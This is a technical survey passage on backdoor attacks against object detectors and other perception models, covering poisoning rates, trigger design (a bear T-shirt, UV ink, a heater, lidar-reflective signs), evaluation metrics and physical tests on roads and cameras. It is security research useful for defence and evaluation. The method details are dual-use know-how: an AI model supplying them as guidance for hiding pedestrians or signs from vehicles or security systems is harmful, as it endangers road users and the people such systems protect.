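BadDet needs false labels, which a person can find by comparing a picture with its boxes. The attack in *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) hides objects of any class by giving triggered objects boxes of zero width and height. The paper notes that human annotators often overlook objects in crowded scenes, so a reviewer may take a missing box for an ordinary mistake.

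The clean-label attacks of Cheng and colleagues leave all the boxes correct, although the noise patterns are visible in the pictures. The results depended heavily on the detector:

| Detector | Share of training pictures poisoned to hide objects | Objects hidden | False hair dryers produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
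| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

The poisoning rates matter as much as the success rates. For Faster R-CNN and DETR, the researchers put the pattern into every training picture, and DETR still found about half of the triggered objects. An attacker who supplies only part of the training data could not poison every picture. Creating false hair dryers required poisoning only 0.16% of the pictures for each detector.

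Cheng and colleagues put the trigger only on objects that the same detector had found without it and that were at least five times as wide and as high as the trigger. Under these conditions, detectors trained without a backdoor missed at most 6.6% of the objects. They also showed that one detector can contain two backdoors. One trigger pattern hid objects in 92.0% of cases, and another created false ones in 98.7%. Both kinds of attack still worked more than 90% of the time on images from a separate driving dataset.

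### What earlier measurements missed

In January 2026, Dunnett and colleagues repeated several of these attacks and measured them more strictly. They used COCO and three detectors: FCOS (a one-stage design), Faster R-CNN, and DINO (a descendant of DETR).

Their main objection to the BadDet results concerns relabelled objects. Chan and colleagues counted a success when the detector reported the false label, without checking whether it also reported the true one. Dunnett and colleagues therefore added a second measure:

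true detection rate = triggered objects still reported with their true label ÷ all triggered objects

For this rate and for the attack success rate, the reported box must overlap the real object with an IoU of at least 0.5. Both rates can be high at the same time because a detector can draw two boxes around one object.

| Detector | BadDet: false label | BadDet: true label kept | BadDet+: false label | BadDet+: true label kept |
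|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

FCOS still reported the true label for about three quarters of the objects, even though BadDet is almost perfect by the usual measure. How much this helps the defender depends on what the rest of the system does with the labels. A robot lawnmower that stops for anything labelled "cat" will still stop if the detector reports both a cat and a plant pot. But a car park barrier that opens for anything labelled "delivery van" will open for a car with that false label, even if the detector also labels it correctly.

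The BadDet success rates in this table are much higher than the 59% to 63% that Chan and colleagues reported for the same attack on COCO. Some of the detectors differ, but the choice of test objects is probably the main reason. Chan and colleagues calculated the rate over all objects of other classes and attributed their lower figures to the many small objects in COCO. Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to a tenth of the object's shorter side and left out objects on which it would be smaller than four pixels. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the attack and images are the same.

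### Why average precision misleads

*Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* measured its attack's success by mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detectors. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over all classes. On images in which every object carried the trigger, a Faster R-CNN without the backdoor scored 35.2 and one with it scored 10.6. The paper took the lower score as evidence that the backdoored model had failed to detect the objects.

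False boxes can also lower mAP, even when no objects disappear. Suppose a picture set contains 100 bicycles and a detector finds them all, but also draws nine stray boxes near each one with the same confidence. Only one box in ten is correct, so average precision is about 10%. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated the attack, the detectors often drew duplicate and phantom boxes near the triggered objects, probably because the training data had contained boxes of zero size. On triggered pictures, the mAP of Faster R-CNN fell to 3.75, although only 44% of the objects disappeared. The mAP of FCOS fell to 4.89, with 29% of the objects disappearing.

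A successful attack can also leave the overall score almost unchanged. When Chan and colleagues made Faster R-CNN miss people in COCO images, its average precision for people fell from 56.8 to 11.2, but its mAP over all 80 classes fell only from 36.9 to 36.1. A fleet operator who monitors only mAP could therefore fail to notice that the detector is missing most pedestrians.

For missing objects, Dunnett and colleagues instead counted the triggered objects that the detector no longer reported with their true label. This is closer to what matters, but they also counted an object as missing if the detector reported it under another label.

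A simple count of missing objects can also be misleading. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* studied detectors that search for whatever classes the user types in. One weak attack on a set of vehicle pictures had a disappearance rate of 100%, but the average precision for the target class was 78.57 both with and without the trigger. According to the paper, a model may suppress a class all the time, so that the trigger has no effect. The equal precision suggests that the detector still produced the boxes but scored them below the 0.5 threshold. Counting only objects that the same detector finds without the trigger, as Cheng and colleagues did, avoids this error.

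### Missing objects under the stricter test

The next table shows how often objects in COCO images went undetected when Dunnett and colleagues scaled the trigger to the size of each object. They also tested their own attack, BadDet+, and two simple improvements to the older attacks.

| Attack | FCOS | Faster R-CNN | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes of zero size | 29% | 44% | 98% |
| The same attack with the boxes removed entirely | 35% | 40% | 97% |
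| Cheng and colleagues, pattern of fixed size in the backgrounds | 33% | 38% | 32% |
| The same attack with patterns of random size | 55% | 62% | 80% |
| BadDet+ | 97% | 98% | 98% |

Much of the clean-label attack's weakness comes from its sensitivity to trigger size. On Faster R-CNN, the attack hid 62% of objects when the test trigger had the same fixed size as in training, but only 38% when the trigger was scaled to the object. The lower figure is more relevant on a street, where a sticker's apparent size changes with its distance from the camera.

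Some of the older attacks also clearly lowered accuracy on clean pictures. The attack with zero-size boxes cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 37.0 to 20.4, which an ordinary acceptance test would reveal. BadDet+ lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN by only about one point, but it lowered DINO's by six, from 50.4 to 44.4. A buyer who knows the published score of a clean DINO would have reason to be suspicious.

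BadDet+ works by adding a penalty to the training loss whenever a box on a triggered object still has a confident score for the true class. The penalty doesn't apply to objects without the trigger, so ordinary detection suffers less. Once the penalty has lowered the true class's score, the poisoned labels determine whether the detector reports a false class or nothing.

The position of the trigger is another weak point in published results. Chan and colleagues tested random positions once, on Faster R-CNN, so Dunnett and colleagues are not quite right that all earlier attacks used a fixed position. The success rate for making people vanish hardly changed in that test, at 67.8% instead of 67.3%, but Chan and colleagues had also varied the position in the training data. When Liu and colleagues trained DETR with a patch in one place, objects vanished 96.7% of the time with the patch in that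 place and 16.2% of the time on average over a grid of positions across the picture. For the attack that relabels every object, success fell from 85.2% to 4.5%. An attacker who can't control where a trigger will appear in the camera's view has to prepare for varied positions during training.

### Tests on real traffic signs

Dunnett and colleagues then trained detectors on photographs of traffic signs with a blue square added digitally, and tested them on separate photographs in which the trigger was physically on the signs. The table gives the BadDet+ results, averaged over three trigger positions on the sign, and adds YOLOv5, a later YOLO model.

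| Detector | Signs hidden, digital trigger | Signs hidden, physical trigger | False label, physical trigger | True label kept, physical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 94% | 60% | 85% | 44% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 62% | 90% | 27% |
| DINO | 98% | 85% | 82% | 19% |
| YOLOv5 | 93% | 66% | 68% | 31% |

The share of hidden signs fell by roughly a third on three of the four detectors when the trigger was physical. The older attacks did worse. The one that used zero-size boxes hid 15% of real signs from FCOS, 27% from DINO, 38% from YOLOv5 and less than 1% from Faster R-CNN.

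For false labels, too, an attack's measured success depends on whether one counts the false labels added or the true labels removed. Under the original BadDet attack, Faster R-CNN gave the false label to 94% of the real signs but kept the true label on 99%, so nearly every sign with the false label also had the true one. On YOLOv5, BadDet did better than BadDet+, putting the false label on 82% of signs and leaving the true label on 22%. Dunnett and colleagues attribute this to YOLOv5's ordinary loss function, which already penalizes any remaining confidence in the true class, so the extra penalty in BadDet+ only interferes.

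These tests use a real camera and a real sticker, but a success rate over a set of pictures does not measure how long an error lasts as a vehicle approaches a sign. The next section covers distance, viewing angle and timing.

### Floods of boxes and general blindness

The attacks so far mostly affect objects near the trigger. In *Detector Collapse*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained detectors to fail across the whole picture when a trigger appeared anywhere in it. One version floods the results with false objects, and the other makes the detector treat everything as background.

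The trigger floods the detector with boxes by acting on several stages at once. It raises the scores that mark regions as objects, raises the class confidences so that more boxes pass the threshold, and shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less. NMS then removes few boxes and has many left to compare. If it checks every pair, 100 boxes require 4,950 comparisons and 10,000 boxes require about 50 million. This growth is at most quadratic, not factorial as Zhang and colleagues describe it, but that is still enough to cause problems.

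On an RTX 3090 graphics card, YOLOv5 normally took 6.3 milliseconds to process a COCO picture, but 137.5 milliseconds to process a triggered one. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each, so the flooded detector would miss about three frames out of four. Faster R-CNN slowed from 94 to 864 milliseconds on the same card. The delay makes this attack a denial of service as well as a source of false positives, and it could affect other software that shares the processor. DETR makes a fixed number of predictions and doesn't use NMS, so a flood could fill its results with false objects but could not cause this particular delay.

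With the trigger in the picture, Faster R-CNN's mAP on COCO was 0.4 in the flood version and 6.6 in the blinding version, compared with 33.2 for a detector without the backdoor on the same pictures. For YOLOv5, mAP was 2.1 in the flood version and 8.5 in the blinding version, compared with 32.6 without the backdoor. mAP is a reasonable measure of the flood version, which aims to make the results useless. It is a weaker measure of the blinding version because, as described above, a score of 6.6 shows severe damage but does not give the share of objects that disappeared.

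A flood of false objects would be hard to miss on screen, and a sudden rise in processing time is easy to log. If a detector misses every object on a quiet road, its output may look just like that for an empty scene. Both kinds of backdoor are also hard to detect with tools that check a model before use. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such tool, which searches for a local trigger that turns one class into another, recognised none of the detectors with scene-wide backdoors.

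### What the attacker has to control

In the strongest results in this section, the attacker runs the training. BadDet+ and Detector Collapse change the loss function. Liu and colleagues assume full control of the model and its training, and they poisoned 30% of the data for their relabelling attacks and 70% for their disappearance attacks. These conditions fit outsourced training and downloaded detectors, but not an attacker who can only alter public data.

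Dunnett and colleagues conclude that an attacker with access only to the data cannot reliably make objects vanish. They raised the poisoning rate of the older attacks to as much as 100% on the traffic signs, but the attacks either stayed weak or degraded the detector's ordinary performance. BadDet had a similar limit, as FCOS and Faster R-CNN still output some true labels even at the highest rate. These two designs train several predictions on the same object, so some of them can keep the true label.

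Their own results for DINO don't fit such a general conclusion. Using only altered data, the version of the attack that removes boxes hid 94% of signs with a digital trigger and 70% of signs with a physical one, while DINO's clean mAP fell only from 59.3 to 56.3. A data-only attack can therefore work well against a detector that suits it, but the attacker may not know which detector the victim will choose. This uncertainty matters less for false objects, because altered data alone produced them more than 90% of the time on every detector that Chan, Cheng and their colleagues tested.

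An owner who trains a detector in-house on outside data should therefore expect attacks that create false objects to work most reliably. The risk of missing objects varies by detector. If a contractor trains the detector, every effect in this section is possible, and inspecting the original data will not reveal a changed loss function.

A contractor may not need to alter the detector's existing weights to plant a backdoor. In the work on open-vocabulary detectors, the attacker adapted a model called Grounding DINO to a customer's data by adding only a small set of learned inputs, known as prompts. The model gave triggered objects the false label in 75% to 100% of cases across six small data sets, and its accuracy on clean images rose because the adaptation itself was useful. But the attack's success rate on the vehicle pictures fell from 79% to 4% when the researchers typed "A Bus" instead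 of "Bus" as the class to search for. They expect that an attacker could overcome this through training.

When owners download a detector and retrain it on their own pictures, how well a trigger survives depends on its effect. Chan and colleagues retrained their COCO detectors on clean pictures from another collection. The trigger still made false people appear more than 92% of the time, and it made real people vanish 63.0% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 50.9% on YOLOv3. The success rate for relabelling single objects fell to about 18%. To relabel an object, the trigger has to outweigh the features of the object's true class, and retraining had changed many of those features. The trigger still turned 38% of cars into people, but only 5% of televisions, a class that the two collections define differently.

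## How a physical trigger sets the time and place of the error

A physical trigger is an object that the model's sensor picks up, such as a sticker on a road sign or a T-shirt on a passer-by. Nobody has to edit the camera's pictures while the system is running. The error lasts as long as the camera sees the object clearly enough, so whoever controls the object controls when and where the model fails, provided the model still recognises the trigger in a real recording.

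### From the object to the model's input

A trigger looks smaller to a camera as it gets farther away. An object of width w at distance d appears about F × w / d pixels wide, where F depends on the lens and the camera's resolution. For a camera that records 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, F is about 1,660, so a 15-centimetre sticker is about 25 pixels wide at 10 metres and 4 pixels wide at 60 metres. Many detectors also shrink the image before they process it. If the image is reduced to 640 pixels across, the sticker is about 8 pixels wide at 10 metres and little more than 1 pixel wide at 60 metres.

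Liu and colleagues measured how the size of a trigger affects an attack on the detector DETR. They trained DETR with a 50-pixel trigger in one corner of the picture and resized the trigger in the test pictures. The attack succeeded 87% of the time at the original size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. In a camera's image, a trigger shrinks from 50 pixels to 10 when it moves five times as far away.

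A flat sticker turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide, and cloth can fold over a pattern. Lighting changes a trigger's colours and contrast, and movement blurs it. A person walking across the view at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 centimetres during a 1/50-second exposure, nearly a fifth of the sticker's width. Compression then discards fine detail, which harms small or faint patterns most.

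An attacker can prepare for these changes by including them in the training data. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticised earlier attacks for working well only in digital tests, and scaled the trigger to each object to imitate distance. Researchers disagree about how much digital and physical results still differ.

### Everyday objects against face recognition

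*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary objects work very well as triggers. The team used a phone to take 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects. For each attack, they chose one object and one volunteer, then labelled pictures of people with that object as the chosen volunteer. These pictures made up 25% of the data they used to adapt three existing face recognition networks. The table shows how often each network then mistook someone with the object for the chosen volunteer.

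| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% |

The earrings failed as a trigger because people wear them at the edge of the face, and the networks relied mainly on the middle. When the researchers placed the earrings on the face, VGG16 gave the wrong name 99% of the time. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered the rate of wrong names from 99% to 81%.

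Some backdoors were easier to notice than one would expect from their success rates, because they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. VGG16 stayed at least 98% accurate on these pictures with every trigger except the earrings. With the dot stickers as the trigger, the accuracy of DenseNet and ResNet50 fell from at least 99% to 90%. A customer who had an honestly trained model for comparison could notice that drop.

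Wenger and colleagues also blurred, compressed and added noise to the test pictures. The sunglasses and the bandana kept working as triggers even when these changes clearly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy. With some of the smaller objects, attack success and accuracy declined together, so image damage that stopped the trigger from working often also kept the model from identifying the person.

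In another test, Wenger and colleagues pasted images of sunglasses and a bandana into the training pictures instead of photographing people who wore them. Real sunglasses and a real bandana still activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted images did.

The main tests favoured the attacker because they used the same ten people and the same objects as the training data, and the attacker could poison pictures of everyone. When the attacker could supply pictures of only 10 of 75 people, four of six objects still worked at least 97% of the time, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. Dao, Le and colleagues point out in *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (2024) that a person who inspects the data can also find the false labels.

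### Object detectors on the road

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion for detectors in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They filmed traffic signs from a car at 30 to 80 kilometres an hour, from 10 to 60 metres away, and cars from a drone about 20 metres above them. The 44 videos contain more than 32,000 frames, and some show no trigger, to check ordinary performance.

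Detectors trained on digitally doctored pictures did not respond effectively to the real triggers, although Doan and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of poisoning works on classifiers. They then developed MORPHING, a method that takes account of how detectors work. They describe it as "remarkably successful", and it also worked when the poisoned pictures had correct labels. In some of their published videos, detectors misidentify several kinds of sign, including stop signs, as 110 km/h limit signs, and cars as motorcycles. In others, the detector misses signs.

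The two studies' results may differ because their tasks differ. Wenger and colleagues gave their models pictures of faces, on which sunglasses cover a large area. A detector in a car has to find a distant sign in a wide scene before reading it, and the trigger covers only part of that sign. A pasted trigger may therefore be realistic enough for a face recognition model but too unlike a physical trigger for a detector.

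How well a pasted trigger imitates a real recording probably matters more than whether the attacker uses editing software. In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) photographed a trigger in different light and at different distances, generated intermediate versions, and pasted these into pictures of signs. Detectors trained on these pictures responded to the real trigger in at least 96% of test photographs taken from 5 metres. But FIGhost's attacker also controls the training, and 5 metres is an easy distance.

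### A T-shirt filmed on video

Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) provide more detailed measurements in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*. Their trigger was a blue T-shirt with a cartoon bear, which cost about $3.50 online. They added 552 photographs of volunteers to about 14,000 ordinary training pictures and drew no box around anyone who wore the blue shirt. They kept the boxes around people who wore black or yellow versions, so the detector could learn that the bear alone was not the trigger.

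The researchers then filmed 19 videos with about 11,800 frames. They counted the attack as successful whenever the detector drew no box that overlapped the wearer with an IoU of at least 0.5. The table gives average success rates for the 16 videos in the main test that showed the trigger. For all four detectors, poisoned data was the only interference in training.

| Scene | Distance | YOLOv3 | YOLOv4 | CenterNet | Faster R-CNN |
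|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors | 1–2 m | 91% | 95% | 100% | 4% |
| Corridor, partly backlit | Up to 5 m | 98% | 100% | 91% | 2% |
| Camera moving around a person | Up to 1 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Open ground | Up to 7 m | 99% | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Car park entrance | Up to 8 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Basketball court, over 10 people | Up to 10 m | 100% | 99% | 100% | 3% |

The three one-stage detectors missed the wearer in nearly every frame, while the two-stage Faster R-CNN usually found them. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to Faster R-CNN's first stage, which trains on a random selection of background regions and so often skips the unlabelled wearer. When they also changed the training procedure, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 94% of frames, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. An attacker who can only supply data would have had little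 success against Faster R-CNN, but a dishonest contractor who also controls the training could have hidden the wearer from any of the four detectors.

Distance and light mattered most when the training data did not cover them. The last 50 of the 552 photographs showed the shirt in poor light or from far away. Trained without them, YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86% of frames on average, and in only 58% in one of the basketball videos. Training with them raised these figures to 98% and 100%. An attack that does poorly in a physical test may therefore need only a few more training photographs to work reliably.

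The backdoor also partly survived the kind of retraining a new owner might do. When the researchers retrained the poisoned CenterNet to recognise two more classes, the backdoor's average success rate fell from 99% to 79%. In one outdoor video, it fell from 97% to 53%.

None of the volunteers who wore the trigger in the test videos had appeared in the training photographs, so the detectors had learned the shirt rather than a particular person. In two other indoor videos, the bystanders did not know about the experiment, and the one-stage detectors missed the wearer in every frame. But all the videos were shot on one model of phone, and the 17 in the main test last only about three minutes in total. The videos also don't test the gap that Doan and colleagues found, because the training pictures showed real people in real shirts.

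### Who controls the trigger

Physical triggers differ in how precisely an attacker can time them, and in how easily other people can set them off.

| Kind of trigger | Control over time | Control over place |
|---|---|---|
| Worn or carried | Good, while the wearer cooperates | Goes wherever the wearer goes |
| Left in the scene | Poor: it acts until someone removes it | Fixed in advance |
| Switched on from a distance | Within seconds | Fixed in advance, with equipment nearby |
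| Formed by how objects stand to each other | Good only if the attacker arranges the objects | Anywhere the arrangement occurs |

The wearer of the bear T-shirt can end the error by turning round. In the video of people walking away from the camera, with the bear out of sight, the detector missed the person in the blue shirt in only 5 of 661 frames. Ma and colleagues also describe a version in which people other than the attacker wear the trigger. If the trigger were a company's uniform, staff would unknowingly activate the backdoor every working day, and a self-driving car could overlook them.

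Clothes that resemble the trigger can cause the error by accident. Ma and colleagues bought three blue shirts with other patterns, and the detector missed the wearers in 0%, 0.4% and 14.5% of frames. The training data had included the bear on other colours but no other pattern on blue, so the detector was less likely to learn that the bear was necessary. The researchers expect that adding pictures of other patterns on blue would reduce these errors.

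An attacker who leaves a trigger in the scene, such as a sticker on a sign, chooses where the error happens, but the timing depends on traffic. The sticker affects every passing vehicle that has the backdoored model, not only the intended target. This leaves more errors for someone to notice, and a road worker may remove the sticker before the target arrives.

An object left on a table or a pavement may also appear anywhere in the camera's view. Liu and colleagues addressed this in DETOUR by photographing an ordinary mug from several sides and pasting it into training pictures at varying sizes and positions. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the mug triggered the error 94% of the time in one corner of the picture and 91% of the time over a grid of positions covering the whole picture. An older attack, trained with the trigger in one place, averaged 21% over the grid. DETOUR's average over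 the grid was 87% when the image of the mug was larger.

These figures come from stored photographs with a picture of a mug pasted in, so they do not account for the lighting, blur and partial covering that a camera would record. For some label-changing attacks, Liu and colleagues also counted a picture as a success if even one object in it received a false label. DETOUR shows that varied training can make a trigger work almost anywhere in a picture, but it has not shown that a real mug would work in front of a real camera. If it did, accidental triggering would be likely, because a detector in an office or a café would see many mugs besides the one used in the experiments.

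FIGhost uses ink that is transparent in normal light and glows red under an ultraviolet lamp. The attacker must apply the ink to the sign beforehand, but can then choose when to trigger the error from a distance. Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on two object detectors and two models that answer questions about pictures, using 104 photographs of signs. The trigger made the models miss signs, mistake blank signs for stop signs and misinterpret what signs meant. Success rates ranged from 94% to 100%.

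The glow is hard to see in bright surroundings. For Faster R-CNN, success fell from 100% at 1,000 lux to 92% at 2,000 and 88% at 3,000. Outdoor daylight is often above 10,000 lux, so these tests represent shade, dusk and artificial light better than a road at noon. The researchers report 95% success in sunny weather, which fits the other figures only if the sign was out of full sun. Success was 90% in rain and 88% in fog, and it dropped markedly when the camera was more than 20 metres away.

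At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers the last 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, or about 43 frames at 30 frames a second. If the detector has already read the sign correctly from further away, a trigger that hides the sign may come too late. Yuan and colleagues argue that the distance limit matters little because cars usually act on a sign only when they are close. However, they tested recognition models, not how a whole vehicle would respond. The glowing trigger is a red heart that imitates common graffiti, so an ordinary painted heart might activate the backdoor without any lamp.

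In *CIS-BA*, the trigger is the position of a person relative to an umbrella, and neither is a trigger alone. The trigger is present when the whole top edge of the person's bounding box lies inside the umbrella's box. The detector then reports the person as a stop sign or misses them, depending on the version of the attack. This worked in at least 95% of frames in each of six videos, at distances of up to 17 metres. It also worked with a second person and a second umbrella. A geometric relation changes less with light and distance than a printed pattern does.

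The exact boundary of such a trigger is hard to control. In three more videos, the umbrella moved in and out of position. The error appeared in 0.5% to 3.9% of frames in which the arrangement did not meet the trigger's definition, depending on the detector and the attack. In one video, YOLOv8 mistook the person for a stop sign in 11% of such frames. In the video with the most errors, the failures and false activations occurred close to the boundary.

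A more serious problem for the attacker is that on a rainy day, anyone holding an umbrella overhead can set off this backdoor, whether or not the attacker is there. An owner who reviews rainy-day recordings therefore has a good chance of finding the errors. A rarer arrangement would avoid this, but the attacker in *CIS-BA* only changes labels on existing pictures, and so needs an arrangement that is already fairly common in the training data, appearing in more than 1,000 of the 118,000 pictures.

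In 2026, *Phantom* also used interactions between objects as a trigger. The attack exploits non-maximum suppression, the step that discards overlapping boxes, and can change labels, move boxes, and make objects appear or disappear. As with *CIS-BA*, strangers might trigger it accidentally by bringing the same objects together in the same way.

### From frames to alerts

A security camera rarely raises an alarm over a single frame. Suppose a system sends an alert when the detector reports an object in at least 3 of 10 consecutive frames. If q is the probability that the detector reports the object in any one frame, and frames are independent, then

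P(alert) = Σ C(10, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(10 − k), summed from k = 3 to k = 10,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 10. The third column of the table uses this formula. The fourth assumes the opposite extreme, in which all ten frames give the same result. Both columns assume that the detector would make no errors without the trigger.

| Effect of the trigger | Outcome for the attacker | Chance with independent frames | Chance if all ten frames agree |
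|---|---|---|---|
| Hides an object in 95% of frames | No alert | 99% | 95% |
| Hides an object in 60% of frames | No alert | 17% | 60% |
| Creates a false object in 60% of frames | False alert | 99% | 60% |
| Creates a false object in 40% of frames | False alert | 83% | 40% |

Under this rule, hiding an object is much harder than faking one. The trigger has to work in at least eight of the ten frames to prevent an alert, but only three to cause a false one. A trigger that works in 60% of frames would therefore usually fail to hide an intruder, but it would very reliably send guards to an empty yard. Requiring detections in more frames before an alert would make false alerts harder to cause, but it would also make real objects easier to hide.

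The difference between hiding an object and creating a false one grows over time. At 30 frames a second, ten separate blocks of ten frames last 3.3 seconds. If frames are independent, a trigger that hides an object in 95% of frames has an 89% chance of preventing alerts in all ten blocks. A trigger that creates a false object in only 20% of frames has a 98% chance of causing at least one alert in that time.

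Real frames are not independent. At 30 frames a second, ten frames cover a third of a second, and the distance, light and viewing angle hardly change in that time. A fold that covers the bear in one frame probably covers it in the next, so successes and failures come in runs. The true chance for a single block usually lies between the last two columns, but we cannot work out where from the average success rate per frame.

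With poisoned data alone, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 14% of frames on average. If every frame had the same independent 14% chance of a miss, the 3-of-10 rule would fail to raise an alert in about six blocks in a million. But the detector missed the wearer in 89% and 81% of frames in two of the car park videos, and in less than 12% in each of the other videos. Applying the formula to each video separately gives a 91% and a 70% chance of no alert in those two, and almost no chance in the others. Averaged over all 16 videos, that is about one block in ten. In the third car park video, filmed at the same entrance, the detector missed the wearer in only 5% of frames, so knowing the location would not have been enough to predict the outcome.

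The same calculation applies to accidental triggers. The look-alike shirt that hid its wearer in 14.5% of frames would almost never prevent an alert if those frames were scattered. The false stop signs that appeared in 11% of frames in the *CIS-BA* video would cause a false alert in about 9% of blocks. The errors in that video occurred near the boundary of the trigger, so a person who happened to hold an umbrella there could cause repeated alerts, while most other people with umbrellas slightly out of position would cause none.

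## Triggers in thermal, lidar, satellite and radar images

A trigger has to show up in whatever the sensor measures, so each kind of sensor needs its own kind of trigger. The bear on the blue T-shirt, for example, would be almost invisible to a thermal camera because the print is about as warm as the cloth around it. Lidar and radar triggers also have to obey the physics of reflection, unless the attacker edits a stored file.

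### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that objects give off and shows warmer surfaces as brighter. A trigger therefore has to be warmer or cooler than its surroundings. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, fitted this formula to a set of thermal images:

p = 0.000142 × T⁴ − 15.5,

where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and p is the brightness on a scale from 0 to 255. A surface at 26.6 °C has a brightness of about 56, and one at 36.8 °C about 245. Ten degrees therefore cover nearly three quarters of the scale.

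Their trigger was an electric heater costing less than $5, attached to a sign. The attacker can turn the heater on remotely, like the ultraviolet lamp in FIGhost, but people nearby see no change.

The researchers planted two kinds of backdoor using only poisoned data. In the object-affecting attack, a trigger on or beside a car changes how the detector treats that car. In the range-affecting attack, a single trigger changes the result for every car within a certain radius of it in the image. Each attack has one version that makes the detector report cars as people and another that makes it miss the cars.

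In the digital tests, the researchers added the trigger to stored pictures and counted only cars that the same detector had found without it. The object-affecting attack made YOLOv5 report up to 98.21% of these cars as people. It succeeded 53% of the time with 1% of the training pictures poisoned, 85% with 2% and 97% with 10%. The attacks worked somewhat less often on Faster R-CNN, where the object-affecting attack succeeded 90% of the time and the range-affecting one 84%.

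A larger radius made the range-affecting attack easier to notice. With a 150-pixel radius in pictures 640 pixels wide, the attack worked on 97% of cars and lowered the detector's clean scores by about one point. With a 300-pixel radius, it worked on 98% of cars, but the clean score fell by 31.8 points for people and 16.4 for cars. The trigger was at the same point in every picture, so this test does not establish that it would work elsewhere in the view.

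Temperature can also determine whether a trigger works. When the researchers poisoned the data only with triggers in one temperature range, triggers outside that range still worked more than half the time. They fixed this by adding correctly labeled pictures with triggers at other temperatures, which served the same purpose as the black and yellow bear shirts. In the range-affecting attack, the temperature set the radius.

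The table shows the results with the real heater. The figures in brackets are error rates at the wrong temperature or, for the roadside trigger, outside the radius.

| Trigger | Cars reported as people | Cars missed |
|---|---|---|
| Beside a car, works when cool | 97.8% (5.8%) | 98.4% (8.7%) |
| Beside a car, works when hot | 97.3% (6.5%) | 95.7% (9.4%) |
| At the roadside, cool, radius of 400 pixels | 94.3% (7.0%) | 95.6% (6.6%) |
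| At the roadside, hot, radius of 600 pixels | 97.0% (5.1%) | 97.9% (6.4%) |

The highest figure, 98.38% before rounding, comes from a test in a parking lot, the only place where Yin and colleagues tested the object-affecting attack with a real heater. They tested the range-affecting attack there and at a traffic intersection, with the camera and the trigger in fixed positions.

These tests show that a real heater can activate a backdoor, but they cover few conditions. The two data sets contain 472 and 488 frames with triggers, and the clean frames for training and evaluation came from the same recordings. On clean frames, the detectors with the object-affecting backdoor scored 3 to 9 points higher than the detector trained without a backdoor. A backdoor should not improve ordinary detection, so the difference is probably due to the small amount of data for the detector without a backdoor,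 about 710 frames.

The air temperature was 30 or 32 °C throughout. Many thermal cameras adjust their brightness scale to the scene, so the same heater could look quite different on a winter night. A brief search in December 2026 found no later backdoor study on thermal cameras, though one may exist.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how long they take to return and how much light comes back. The result is a point cloud, in which each point has a position and a brightness. A trigger has to be an object or surface that produces a recognisable group of points.

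Someone who edits a stored point cloud can add points anywhere and give them any brightness. *MOBA*, a 2026 conference paper by Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, says this is why earlier digital triggers did poorly on real sensors. The light returning from a real surface depends on its material and on the angle at which the beam hits it. Polished metal reflects most of the beam in one direction, usually away from the sensor, while a matt surface scatters it widely, so some light returns from almost any angle.

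Lidar beams spread out, so the number of points on a flat sign falls with the square of its distance. A sign that produces 100 points at 10 metres produces about 25 at 20 metres and 4 at 50 metres. Some earlier attackers used small triggers that produced too few points to be reliable, while others used large ones that are easy to notice, such as a big ball on a car's roof.

Chaturvedi and colleagues first compared common materials in a model of reflection and chose titanium dioxide, a white pigment, because it scatters light well. They then imitated its brightness in the training data, using an average over all angles because an attacker can't know the angle in advance. They also reduced the number of points with distance. The physical trigger looked like a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window.

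They poisoned KITTI, a public collection of driving data, and used it to train four detectors. For the test, they recorded about 500 new samples with a lidar and a camera, placing real signs at varying distances and angles. In the main version of the attack, the trigger makes the detector draw a box that is much too small for the car.

| Detector | Best earlier attack | MOBA | MOBA without averaging over angles | MOBA without adjusting for distance |
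|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 50% | 94% | 84% | 80% |
| SECOND | 40% | 94% | 57% | 80% |
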